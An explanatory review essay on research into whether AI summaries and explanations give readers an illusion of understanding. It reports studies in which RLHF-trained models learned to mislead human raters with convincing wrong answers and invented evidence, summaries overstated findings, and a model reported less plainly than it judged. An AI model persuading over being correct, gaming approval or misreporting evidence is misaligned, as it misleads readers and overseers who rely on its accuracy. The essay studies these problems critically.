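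Two marketing researchers, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, studied what people learn from AI summaries. Their seven experiments had 10,462 participants in total, according to the abstract quoted in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Participants learned about a topic, such as vegetable gardening, from either a chatbot like ChatGPT or an ordinary Google search (Çelebi, *Study shows AI summaries kill motivation to check sources*, 2025). They then wrote advice for a friend (Melumad, *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, 2025).

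People who had used a chatbot wrote less informative advice than people who had searched the web. In one experiment, 1,501 other people read the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. These readers found the chatbot-based advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). The effect held even when the chatbot and the web pages gave the same core facts. It also held with a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. About 800 people took part in that experiment, and only around a quarter opened a link, Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* reports.

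The chatbot users also said they had learned less, so both their felt and demonstrated knowledge were lower. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI summaries always leave people thinking they know more than they do. But both groups may still have been overconfident, since participants rated their own learning while strangers rated their advice, and the difference between those ratings doesn't measure overconfidence. People might also rate their learning partly by how much work they did. Someone can think they learned little and still overestimate how well they could explain the subject.

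The advice participants wrote is a rough test of their understanding. Melumad and Yun found that chatbot users were less invested in what they wrote, so some may have known more than they put down. Questions about why a particular plant needs a particular soil would have tested their understanding more directly.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested objectively how well people understood computer code. They analysed the results of 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short program alone, produced another with a chatbot's help, and read only the task description for a third. Nobody knew that a test was coming. Participants rated how well they understood the two programs they had produced. The researchers then planted errors in both programs, and in a ready-made third one, for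 the participants to find without aids.

| | Own code | Generated with the chatbot | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average self-rating (of 5) | 4.7 | 4.3 | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average seconds per error | 37 | 60 | 109 |

Of the 33 people with usable ratings, 12 said they understood their own code better, 3 said the opposite and 18 rated both programs the same. The test results broadly matched the ratings. People understood generated code slightly less well than their own and much better than code they had never seen. A rating one point higher was associated with about 20% less time per error found. These programmers had a fair idea of what they understood, although about half reported no difference between the two programs and the averages show a modest one.

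The programs were very small, with one method each, and most ratings were at or near the top of the scale, which left little room to detect overconfidence. The test also partly measured memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, against 34% in the generated code. The chatbot ran on a fairly small open model, Qwen3-32B, so participants often had to correct its output, which may have improved their understanding. Oertel and colleagues say that a stronger model could require fewer corrections and so lead to less understanding, though it might also produce code closer to what developers expect.

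These programmers also got feedback when they ran their programs and saw tests fail, and five of them said that their earlier mistakes had shown them where to look for errors. A person can misunderstand an AI's summary of a paper without getting any such feedback, so I would be wary of taking the programmers' accurate ratings as a sign that readers' ratings are accurate too.

### Scores from tests without the AI

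Koch summarises the best-known classroom experiment, in which Bastani and colleagues tested two maths tutors built on GPT-4 with 994 students. One worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and the other had safeguards meant to protect learning. During practice, the ordinary version raised performance by 48% and the safeguarded one by 127%. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary version did 17% worse than students who had never had it. The safeguards removed much of this harm.

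In *Chat GPT as cognitive crutch*, Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study artificial intelligence with ChatGPT or by traditional methods. The traditional group did better on a surprise test 45 days later, by 11 percent according to ScienceAlert's *Study finds ChatGPT may help you learn faster but there's a catch*. Oertel and colleagues cite a similar result from Shen and Tamkin, who had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI assistance scored lower on a quiz about it. But Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension.

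Other trials found that AI helped people learn. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* is a meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials in which a total of 955 students learned with or without language models as personalised learning aids. The aids raised knowledge scores by 0.53 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with an aid would score higher than about 70% of the students without one. The results varied so much that the next trial could plausibly find anything from substantial harm to a very large benefit, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. *The calculator analogy* describes four other meta-analyses from 2025 that found moderate to large average gains in achievement and knowledge.

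Simpler wording can also help, as it did in Markowitz's experiment with GPT-4's summaries. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which text simplified by ChatGPT improved students' reading comprehension. It also cites an experiment by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood AI-generated summaries less accurately than the original texts, possibly because the summaries left out details those readers would have used. A summary can therefore be more useful to readers who would have struggled with the original.

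These results make it hard to claim that AI help generally lowers comprehension. They provide little evidence about illusions of understanding, which also depend on how well the students expected to do.

### What ratings alone can't show

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) collected ratings of understanding and trust in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* but did not test comprehension. Their 128 participants looked at charts that show how a machine learning model reached its predictions, for example by ranking the factors that counted most. Such charts are hard for non-specialists to read. Each participant saw charts with and without an explanation written by a language model, across seven decision scenarios. With the explanation, ratings of understanding rose by 0.35 points on a 5-point scale and ratings of trust by 0.26.

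A rise of 0.35 points in the ratings doesn't show whether the explanation improved participants' comprehension. Suppose they had also answered ten questions about each chart, and had got five right without the explanation. With it, they might have got seven right, which would mean it taught them something. They might also have got five, which would mean it only made them feel better informed, or four, which would mean it misled them. Even seven wouldn't show whether their confidence had risen too far, because nobody knows how many more right answers should accompany a 0.35-point rise.

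The design is otherwise careful. Truss and colleagues registered their plans in advance, and ratings rose in all seven scenarios, so the increase is probably real. But ratings don't test comprehension, however many scenarios they cover. The gains were largest among people with the least experience of such charts. They had the most to learn, but novices were also the ones who gave bad explanations higher ratings when someone added an irrelevant sentence about the brain.

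The trust ratings raise a similar problem. In Truss and colleagues' statistical analysis, the rise in perceived understanding accounted for part of the rise in trust. People may have trusted the model more because they understood it better, or a pleasant, fluent text may have raised both ratings. They acknowledge that their design could not objectively measure how well participants understood the model. The ratings also can't show whether the extra trust was deserved, since a good explanation of a bad model should make people trust the model less.

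### Lower comprehension, or still higher confidence?

People usually do better while they have an AI at hand. In the one large experiment with an unaided comparison group, their confidence rose by about as much as their scores, so they were as overconfident with AI as without it. Once the AI is gone, they may have learned more or less than people who didn't use it, and a classroom experiment suggests that this depends partly on whether the tool does the work for them.

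The gap between confidence and comprehension widened most clearly in Aslanov and Felmer's chatbot group, whose members also explained things less accurately than people who had read the same text. This is a worse outcome than if comprehension had risen and confidence had risen more, but the evidence is a modest statistical result from 102 students.

None of these experiments asked people to explain why a research result holds, apply it to a new case or find a flaw in it. Koch predicts that AI will improve people's output more than their self-assessment when the output is easy to judge superficially and the reasoning behind it is hard to inspect. Research papers fit that description better than zippers or logic puzzles do, but Koch offers the prediction as a proposition for future experiments to test.

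## Can readers tell when a persuasive AI explanation is wrong?

Readers often can't tell, at least when they have no other way to check the claim. People can believe a false claim more when it comes with a false explanation than when it is simply stated, and arguments for an AI's answer tend to make readers accept it whether it is right or wrong. Training a language model on human approval can reward it for convincing people as well as for being correct, even if nobody intends this. Texts about research can have subtler faults. A summary may turn a narrow finding into a general one, or a paper may present a theory that its author chose after seeing the result.

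Most experiments on this question measure whether people believe a claim or accept an answer. Someone who accepts a false explanation probably also has an illusion of understanding, since they think they know why something is true when it isn't. Researchers have rarely tested for that illusion directly.

### False explanations of news headlines

For *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 11,780 judgments of news headlines from 589 people. Participants rated how true each headline was from 1 to 5, saw feedback from an AI, and could then change their rating. The feedback gave a verdict, "This is true" or "This is false", which was wrong when the feedback was deceptive. Some people saw only the verdict. Others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model, which had completed the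 sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because".

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. In both cases, the explanation increased the verdict's effect by a little over 40%.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that this may be because false explanations are more novel or emotional. Another possibility is that ratings had more room to move in the deceptive direction. If someone already rates a true headline at 4, an honest explanation can raise the rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three. This comparison was not preregistered,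 so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between explanations and bare verdicts.

Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning the reason given would not have supported the verdict even if true. For false headlines, invalid explanations led to belief ratings 0.35 points lower than valid ones did. For true headlines, belief was also lower with invalid explanations, by 0.31 points, though this difference could be chance. Danry and colleagues take the first result as a sign that people can notice bad logic, and recommend teaching them to do it better. But lower belief in a true headline means that the deception worked better, so perhaps an invalid argument just makes people doubt the headline, whichever verdict it supports.

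Scores on a short test of reflective thinking did not predict who would resist the deceptive explanations. People who said they knew more about a topic were slightly more inclined to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. They may have overrated their knowledge, so real expertise may still protect readers.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates for *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* because they wanted readers who could follow an explanation but not check the answer. They showed the participants maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

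Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the model's answers. A second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it had generated while working on the problem, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth, the one-sided group, read an explanation, written afterwards by another model, that argued for the answer. The fifth, the two-sided group, read one that argued both for and against it.

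| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 45.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 49.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 42.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 53.1% |

One-sided explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Only the group given two-sided explanations rejected more than half of the wrong answers.

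This is probably because a one-sided explanation gives readers reasons to accept the answer and none to reject it, even when the answer is wrong. An explanation that also argues against the answer can point to a real mistake if the answer is wrong, but only to weaker objections if it is right. Readers can use that difference even if they could never have found the mistake themselves. Suppose an AI writes that the lie detector from the earlier example will catch new kinds of lies. A one-sided explanation might cite the detector's 95% success rate, while a two-sided one might add that all the test lies came from the same collection as the training lies. Many readers wouldn't have thought to ask where the test lies came from, but they can see why it matters.

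This only works if the model finds better objections to wrong answers than to right ones. If its objections are equally good for both, readers will just become more suspicious. The table shows some sign of this, since the two-sided group accepted fewer right answers than the groups that saw one-sided explanations or traces. Counterarguments may also make people who know the subject doubt themselves. When people said they knew the answer to a problem immediately, the two-sided group judged 61.5% of answers correctly, compared with 80.0% for the group that saw only answers, although few judgments fell into this category.

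Palod and colleagues describe two-sided explanations as the only format that made readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support that. Summaries also improved both columns of the table, though by less, and reasoning traces matched two-sided explanations on overall accuracy, at 60.4%. The two-sided format is promising, but the evidence for it is also thin because the groups were small. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a gap of seven points, like the one between the two-sided and answer-only groups, could easily arise by chance.

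After each problem, people said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. One-sided explanations were rated best, with 83% of responses favourable. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, though only half of all the answers were right. Their judgments were 55.8% accurate in these cases, compared with 66.7% when they found the trace unhelpful. Feeling that they had followed the reasoning was therefore, if anything, a sign that they were judging the answer less accurately.

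Explanations that argue both ways don't always improve resolution. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an earlier fact-checking experiment, compared several kinds of AI help, including explanations for and against a claim. People who read explanations of either kind were less confident in both their right and wrong judgments than people who read retrieved source passages. This resembles the general loss of confidence that Meyers found after people failed to explain a zipper.

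### Good explanations of the wrong thing

Developers often have people or other AI models rate explanations for clarity and plausibility. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether highly rated explanations improve decisions. They used a simple machine-learning model that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. Two language models wrote short explanations based on its forecasts and on figures showing which inputs had mattered most. The same method had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 for quality in earlier research.

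The readers in these experiments were also language models, so the results are at best a hint about people. The explanations produced no clear gain in accuracy across four kinds of task, such as estimating how far off a forecast was. In one experiment, the researchers sometimes gave the readers an explanation of a different week's forecast as a placebo. Readers were 45.8% accurate with the mismatched explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.0% with none. Their average confidence was 3.90, 3.95 and 3.81 out of 5, respectively. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having text to read raised confidence regardless of its content, but the rise was tiny and, for the mismatched text, statistically borderline.

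The last experiment found a larger effect. Lukassen and colleagues altered the past consumption figures so that cold weeks looked unusually low and warm weeks unusually high, which made the forecasts unreliable. The explanations described these forecasts faithfully and made them sound sensible. Judges flagged 30% of the unreliable forecasts when they had no explanation and 15% when they had one. An explanation could be accurate in every sentence about how the model reached its forecast and still wrongly reassure readers that the forecast was reliable.

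*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a small study in which 28 people predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions, with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Unlike the drop in the zipper experiments, this result compares confidence with an objective test.

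*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) reports the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues that Koch reviewed. Longer explanations also raised people's confidence without improving their judgment. But people did respond to the AI's stated uncertainty, and were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am somewhat sure". A model that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong could therefore help its readers. The models tested, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, are old, but the result depends more on readers than on the models.

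### How training on approval can reward persuasion

A language model can become misleading without anyone asking it to mislead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Training then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. If people miss certain errors, the second model will probably score answers containing those errors as highly as correct ones.

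A made-up example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly, and raters approve every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, for an approval rate of 75%. If the model makes its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 70% of them, its approval rate rises to 85%. To reach 85% through accuracy alone, it would have to answer 70% of the questions correctly. On hard questions, learning to argue better for wrong answers may be much easier than learning to give more correct ones.

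Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, were the first to demonstrate this systematically with human readers and an ordinary training process. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. Readers had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. The table shows how often readers accepted wrong outputs.

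| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward learned from judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward learned from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Readers' overall approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the model was trained, but its outputs were hardly more often correct. Readers did not put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

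Wen and colleagues also found that, before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending another, which revealed the error. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Both versions made up evidence, but the trained version's was more believable, such as statistics in what looked like a quotation. Programs also became harder to read after training, so readers relied on simple tests, which wrong programs often passed. One program passed every test a reader wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

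The best evidence that the flawed reward caused this is a comparison in which Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness. These models improved at the tasks and misled readers far less often when they were wrong, so reinforcement learning itself was not the cause. The programming result is a little less direct because the study used passing two simple tests as a proxy for human approval, although this proxy agreed with readers' judgments almost as well as readers agreed with one another. The models had only 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current systems.

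*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on feedback raised the share of answers that got a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, this training also made four kinds of misleading language more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Paltering is especially hard for readers to detect because checking each sentence won't expose it.

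People may also approve of an answer because it agrees with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues in which human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model excessively flattering. Users may complain about flattery, but a hidden flaw in a plausible argument is harder to notice, and readers who never find it have no reason to complain.

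### Summaries that claim too much

An AI-written summary can mislead without inventing anything. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping the limits on who or what it applies to, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

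In one example, a trial found that the drug dulaglutide, given weekly at one of two doses, improved blood-sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes over 26 weeks, compared with a placebo. A summary by Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the doses, the comparison and the time limit, and added a claim about safety.

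Peters and Chin-Yee found at least one broad conclusion in 20 of 100 medical abstracts. When the models were simply asked to summarize the abstracts, the number rose to 65 for ChatGPT-4o, 46 for DeepSeek and 89 for Llama 3.3. When they were told not to introduce inaccuracies, it rose further, to 80, 87 and 93 respectively. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in AI summaries than in summaries experts had written for a medical digest.

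Anthropic's Claude models did best. Peters and Chin-Yee found no statistically significant difference between Claude's summaries and the originals, and recommended using Claude. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad summaries from the abstracts, of which only 20 were broad themselves.

Some of these changes matter much less than others. If an abstract reports that coffee "did not" cause significantly more early heartbeats and the summary has "does not", the summary counts as an overgeneralisation, but few readers would be badly misled. The researchers did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, or test what readers took from them. But if a summary drops the limits of a finding, readers can't recover them from the summary. In the lie-detection example, the 95% might apply only to one model and one set of questions. The summary "the classifier detects 95% of AI lies" would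 be easy to understand but would leave out what a reader needs to predict when the classifier fails.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may broaden findings partly because they are trained for human approval, and raters may prefer confident and widely applicable answers. They did not test this. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated unqualified scientific generalisations more highly than either laypeople or experts did, so models may also broaden findings because they treat broad statements as more credible than people do.

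*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest thing to a retest on newer models, but it uses a different method. The researchers studied systems that read many documents and write a report with citations. They define smoothing as drawing a conclusion stronger than the cited evidence supports. Their software extracts a report's main conclusions, then searches the cited documents for support, limits and contrary findings. An AI judge compares each conclusion with this evidence and scores it from 1, for no smoothing, to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially too strong.

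On one set of research questions, 27% of GPT Sol 5.6's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. About a third of Gemini's conclusions scored at least 4. The problem clearly persists in models newer than those of 2025, although Claude no longer had the best results. These percentages depend on the AI judge and on a deliberately sceptical search for contrary evidence, so they may include simplifications that a human editor would allow. Part of the cause is that models cite pages they haven't opened. GPT Luna 5.6, a model related to GPT Sol, opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

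More capable models may not write more candid summaries. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of 40 new research questions to be unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it said so plainly only 8% of the time, and otherwise made existing papers sound as if they had partly answered the question. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but had a larger gap between what they judged and what they reported. Zyskind raised Astra's rate of clear statements to 95% by having it judge the question and check the cited papers in separate steps, then putting the results into a fixed answer format. Since Astra could already judge the questions correctly, asking for an explicit verdict may help a reader more than switching to a more capable model.

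Caveats in the text don't always help readers notice that an explanation is wrong. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* describes a case in which GPT-5 was asked whether surgery to fix the shoulder blade improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy. GPT-5 acknowledged that there were no randomised trials but still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". In *Faithful by Design* (2026), unsupported claims were the worst fault in AI-written summaries of clinical trials, and the summaries tended to present results favourably.

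AI can be much more accurate on narrower tasks. For *SciZoom* (2026), two specialists checked 223 AI-written statements about the contributions of 50 machine-learning and language-processing papers. They judged 91.7% fully supported by the papers and none wholly unsupported. But a list of contributions stays close to what a paper's authors claim, and a model can accurately copy an exaggerated claim. Drawing a conclusion from several papers, or deciding what a trial means for patients, leaves more room for error.

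### Theories written after the result

Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, used language models to write hundreds of complete finance papers. They first screened more than 30,000 signals from company accounts that might predict stock returns, and kept the 95 that passed a demanding set of statistical tests. The language models then wrote the papers, including introductions that explained why each signal should work.

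For each signal, Novy-Marx and Velikov had the models write four papers from the same data and results. One explained the result by the slow spread of information among investors, one used a theory based on companies' production decisions, and one used a theory based on people's consumption. In the fourth, the model could choose any explanation. In their 2025 working paper, they also reported that some of the literature cited in support of these theories did not exist.

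Economists and psychologists call this practice HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known. It is much older than AI, but a language model can supply several theories for a result at once, where a person would need time and ingenuity to invent a good one. Novy-Marx and Velikov present their experiment partly as a warning that AI could industrialise the practice.

HARKing makes a result look better supported than it is. Finding a pattern is some evidence for a theory that predicted it in advance, but little evidence for a theory chosen because it fits the pattern, since the fit is guaranteed. Searching through many signals also produces chance findings. Among 30,000 worthless signals, about 1,500 would pass a conventional 5% significance test by luck. Novy-Marx and Velikov's tests were much stricter, so many of their 95 signals may be real, but a persuasive theory written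 to fit them adds no further reason to think so.

A reader of just one of these papers would find a real statistical result and a coherent account of it, with no sign of the three other accounts. Novy-Marx and Velikov did not test readers, but even a good comprehension test could miss this problem. A reader might explain the slow-information theory perfectly and apply it to a new company, and so appear to understand why the signal works, even though the data would have fitted the production theory just as well. To detect the problem, testers would have to ask which further observation would favour one theory over the other.

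## Are expert readers of AI-written papers better protected?

Experts have some protection, but less than they might expect. They have more of the knowledge and reasoning needed to assess a paper's claims, methods and evidence. But people overrate how well they can explain the subject they studied, and when researchers plant serious errors in papers to test reviewers, the reviewers miss most of them. Experts who read AI-written machine-learning papers in 2026 often complained that they couldn't follow them. Readers who know they are confused aren't under an illusion of understanding, but this safeguard will weaken if language models learn to write clearly about weak research.

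### Forgotten details

In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) asked whether people who know more about a subject are better at judging how well they can explain it. Expertise made people more confident that they could explain a wide range of things, but the limits of their understanding surprised them when they gave full explanations.

People with more education accurately judged how well they could explain topics that were merely familiar, but overrated how well they could explain topics related to their college major. A third experiment found that they made this mistake because they didn't realise how much detail they had forgotten since studying the subject. For example, a chemistry graduate might remember once being able to explain how a catalyst works, but not notice that they have forgotten the steps.

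A college major gives someone only modest expertise, and working scientists use much of their knowledge every day. Forgetting also can't explain why someone would misunderstand a paper they read that morning. But it could affect how they judge the paper, if they rely on a statistical method they last studied ten years ago and remember less of it than they think. As in the zipper experiments, some of people's surprise after explaining may come from a general loss of confidence.

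Expertise protects people from some misleading cues. The neuroscience experts in Weisberg and Keil's experiment were not persuaded by an irrelevant sentence about the brain. But an expert may recognize a bad argument in their field and still overestimate how well they could explain the field themselves.

### How many errors reviewers find

Peer review allows a more objective test, because researchers can plant errors in a paper and count how many the reviewers report. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, in this way. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review, the researchers took three papers that journals had already accepted and added nine major and five minor errors. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper.

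Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about three in ten. They most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, but fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not reject the papers noticed it.

Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to one of two kinds of short training or to none, and the training made only a slight difference. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, reached a similar conclusion from ten studies of reviewer training. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

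Having several reviewers, as journals usually do, helps. If each of three reviewers independently had a 30% chance of spotting a given error, all three would miss it about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so they would miss about three of the nine errors on average. Real reviewers would probably miss more, because they tend to overlook the same difficult errors.

Some reviewers may have noticed errors without reporting them, since a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewers who did not reject the papers reported fewer errors than those who did.

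Error counts alone can't show an illusion of understanding, because reviewers may suspect that they missed some errors. Researchers would also have to ask them what share of the errors they thought they had found. The experiment does provide a baseline for judging how well experts review AI-written papers. If experts miss half the serious errors in an AI-written paper, they may be doing no worse than they do with papers written by people.

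### Abstracts that made no sense to specialists

A workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The program chairs, who are specialists in the field, read hundreds of the 2026 abstracts. They often read an abstract three times and still didn't know what it claimed. They rejected 59 submissions before review because the abstract was incomprehensible or the paper contained blatantly invented references.

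The chairs then ran all the papers and reviews through an AI-text detector, which scored each passage separately. They counted a paper as heavily AI-written if the detector flagged at least three-quarters of its passages, and a review as AI-written only if the detector flagged every passage. They left out papers and reviews that fell in between.

The heavily AI-written papers received an average recommendation score of 3.82 in AI-written reviews and 3.08 in human-written reviews. Those averages could differ only because the two kinds of review covered different papers, so the chairs also compared scores on 24 heavily AI-written papers that had received at least one review of each kind. On the same paper, scores in AI-written reviews were 1.38 points higher on average. All four component ratings were also higher in the AI-written reviews.

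The comparison of 24 papers rules out that AI-written reviews gave higher scores because they happened to go to better papers, but it doesn't show the actual reason. Language models may give higher scores to AI-written prose in particular, or to all papers. People who have a language model write their reviews may also be less expert, or less interested in the paper, than those who write their own. The lower scores in human-written reviews aren't necessarily more accurate, since some reviewers may have recognised the AI style and marked the paper down for it.

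The detector has its own limits:

- It judges how a text is written, so it can't tell whether an AI did the research or only polished the English. A flagged review could express a person's own opinion in a language model's words.
- Reviews are short, often just a few passages, which makes their classification coarser than that of papers.
- It can mistake human writing for AI writing. Pangram, the company that makes it, reports that version 3.3 reduced such errors for non-native English. The chairs used version 3.3.2, but fewer errors doesn't mean none.

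Even so, the human-written reviews suggest that many experts were unimpressed by these papers. Heavily AI-written papers had a much lower acceptance rate than papers that read as human-written. Over 90% of the papers the workshop spotlighted had fewer than a quarter of their passages flagged. But half of all reviews contained at least one flagged passage, so authors and editors can't assume that a review reflects an expert's judgment.

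### Reviewing an AI's answer to your own question

Few reviewers know a paper's subject as well as someone who has just spent months on the same question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, recruited such reviewers for what they call shadow evaluations. The Princeton-led team took the research questions of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not yet public. They gave each question to an AI agent, which had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model Claude Opus 4.8 and access to specialised chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers using a conference review form.

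One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers set during training. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data made the model substantially less accurate.

| Reviewer's rating | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
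|---|---|---|
| Quality (of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Confidence in the review (of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Both overall scores meant rejection. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called the prose "dense and heavily hedged" and complained that its terminology drifted and that readers had to consult the appendix to interpret the results. Viet Nguyen found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important" in the alarm paper, whose method section was full of irrelevant engineering details. Both reviewers were reading more accessible rewrites, which Kirgis and colleagues had requested because the agents' original drafts were so hard to read.

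Nguyen gave a confidence score of 5, which the form defines as "absolutely certain". Yet Nguyen couldn't tell which alarm had produced the results in one of the tables, because the main text and the appendix described different procedures. The score is compatible with this confusion, since Nguyen was certain that the paper deserved rejection and aware of not understanding part of it. Someone with less knowledge might not have noticed the conflict between the two descriptions.

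The reviewers also used their expertise to find faults in the research itself. Nguyen pointed out that the agent's work largely repeated published research, whichever procedure it had used. The agent had also tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could, which doesn't follow. Africa noticed that the agent had trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait partly by counting typical words. This could make the agent's control over the model's personality look better than it was.

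Both reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and both had already answered the question in their own way. In a side comment, Africa wrote that the agent's paper missed the point of the original one, a criticism an ordinary reviewer could not have made. The team's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges these possible biases, the small sample of two papers, and that its writers are known for a particular position in the debate over AI automating AI research.

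Prejudice is unlikely to explain all the complaints, because AI reviewers raised many of the same ones. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and a review form, criticised the personality paper for a 40-line passage of hedging. It never recommended accepting a draft, but it was milder than the human experts and usually gave a "weak reject". Another, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. AI reviewers can therefore identify real faults and still be too lenient in their verdicts, which fits the higher scores at the workshop.

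The shadow evaluations report what two well-prepared experts noticed. Nobody planted errors in the agents' papers or tested how well the reviewers understood them, so the evaluations don't measure what the experts missed. The agents' prose may also differ from that of newer systems, since the team could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, whose AI research abilities the company had deliberately limited.

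### When confusion is a useful warning

Research on fluent text predicts that readers of AI-written papers will feel they understand more than they do, but the workshop chairs and the two reviewers had the opposite experience. So have some journal editors, according to *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* (Reiter, 2026). Reiter edits TACL, a computational linguistics journal whose editors reject a paper without review if they can't understand it after 10 to 15 minutes. In Reiter's view, many and perhaps most papers written by language models fail this test because their paragraphs don't connect into an argument, even though the individual sentences are fine.

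Length may explain the difference. Most of the experiments on fluency and jargon used explanations of a few sentences, where a text can seem clear if each sentence does. A nine-page paper gives readers many more chances to notice that the parts don't fit together. So the same reader could be confused by an AI-written paper and falsely reassured by a one-paragraph summary of it.

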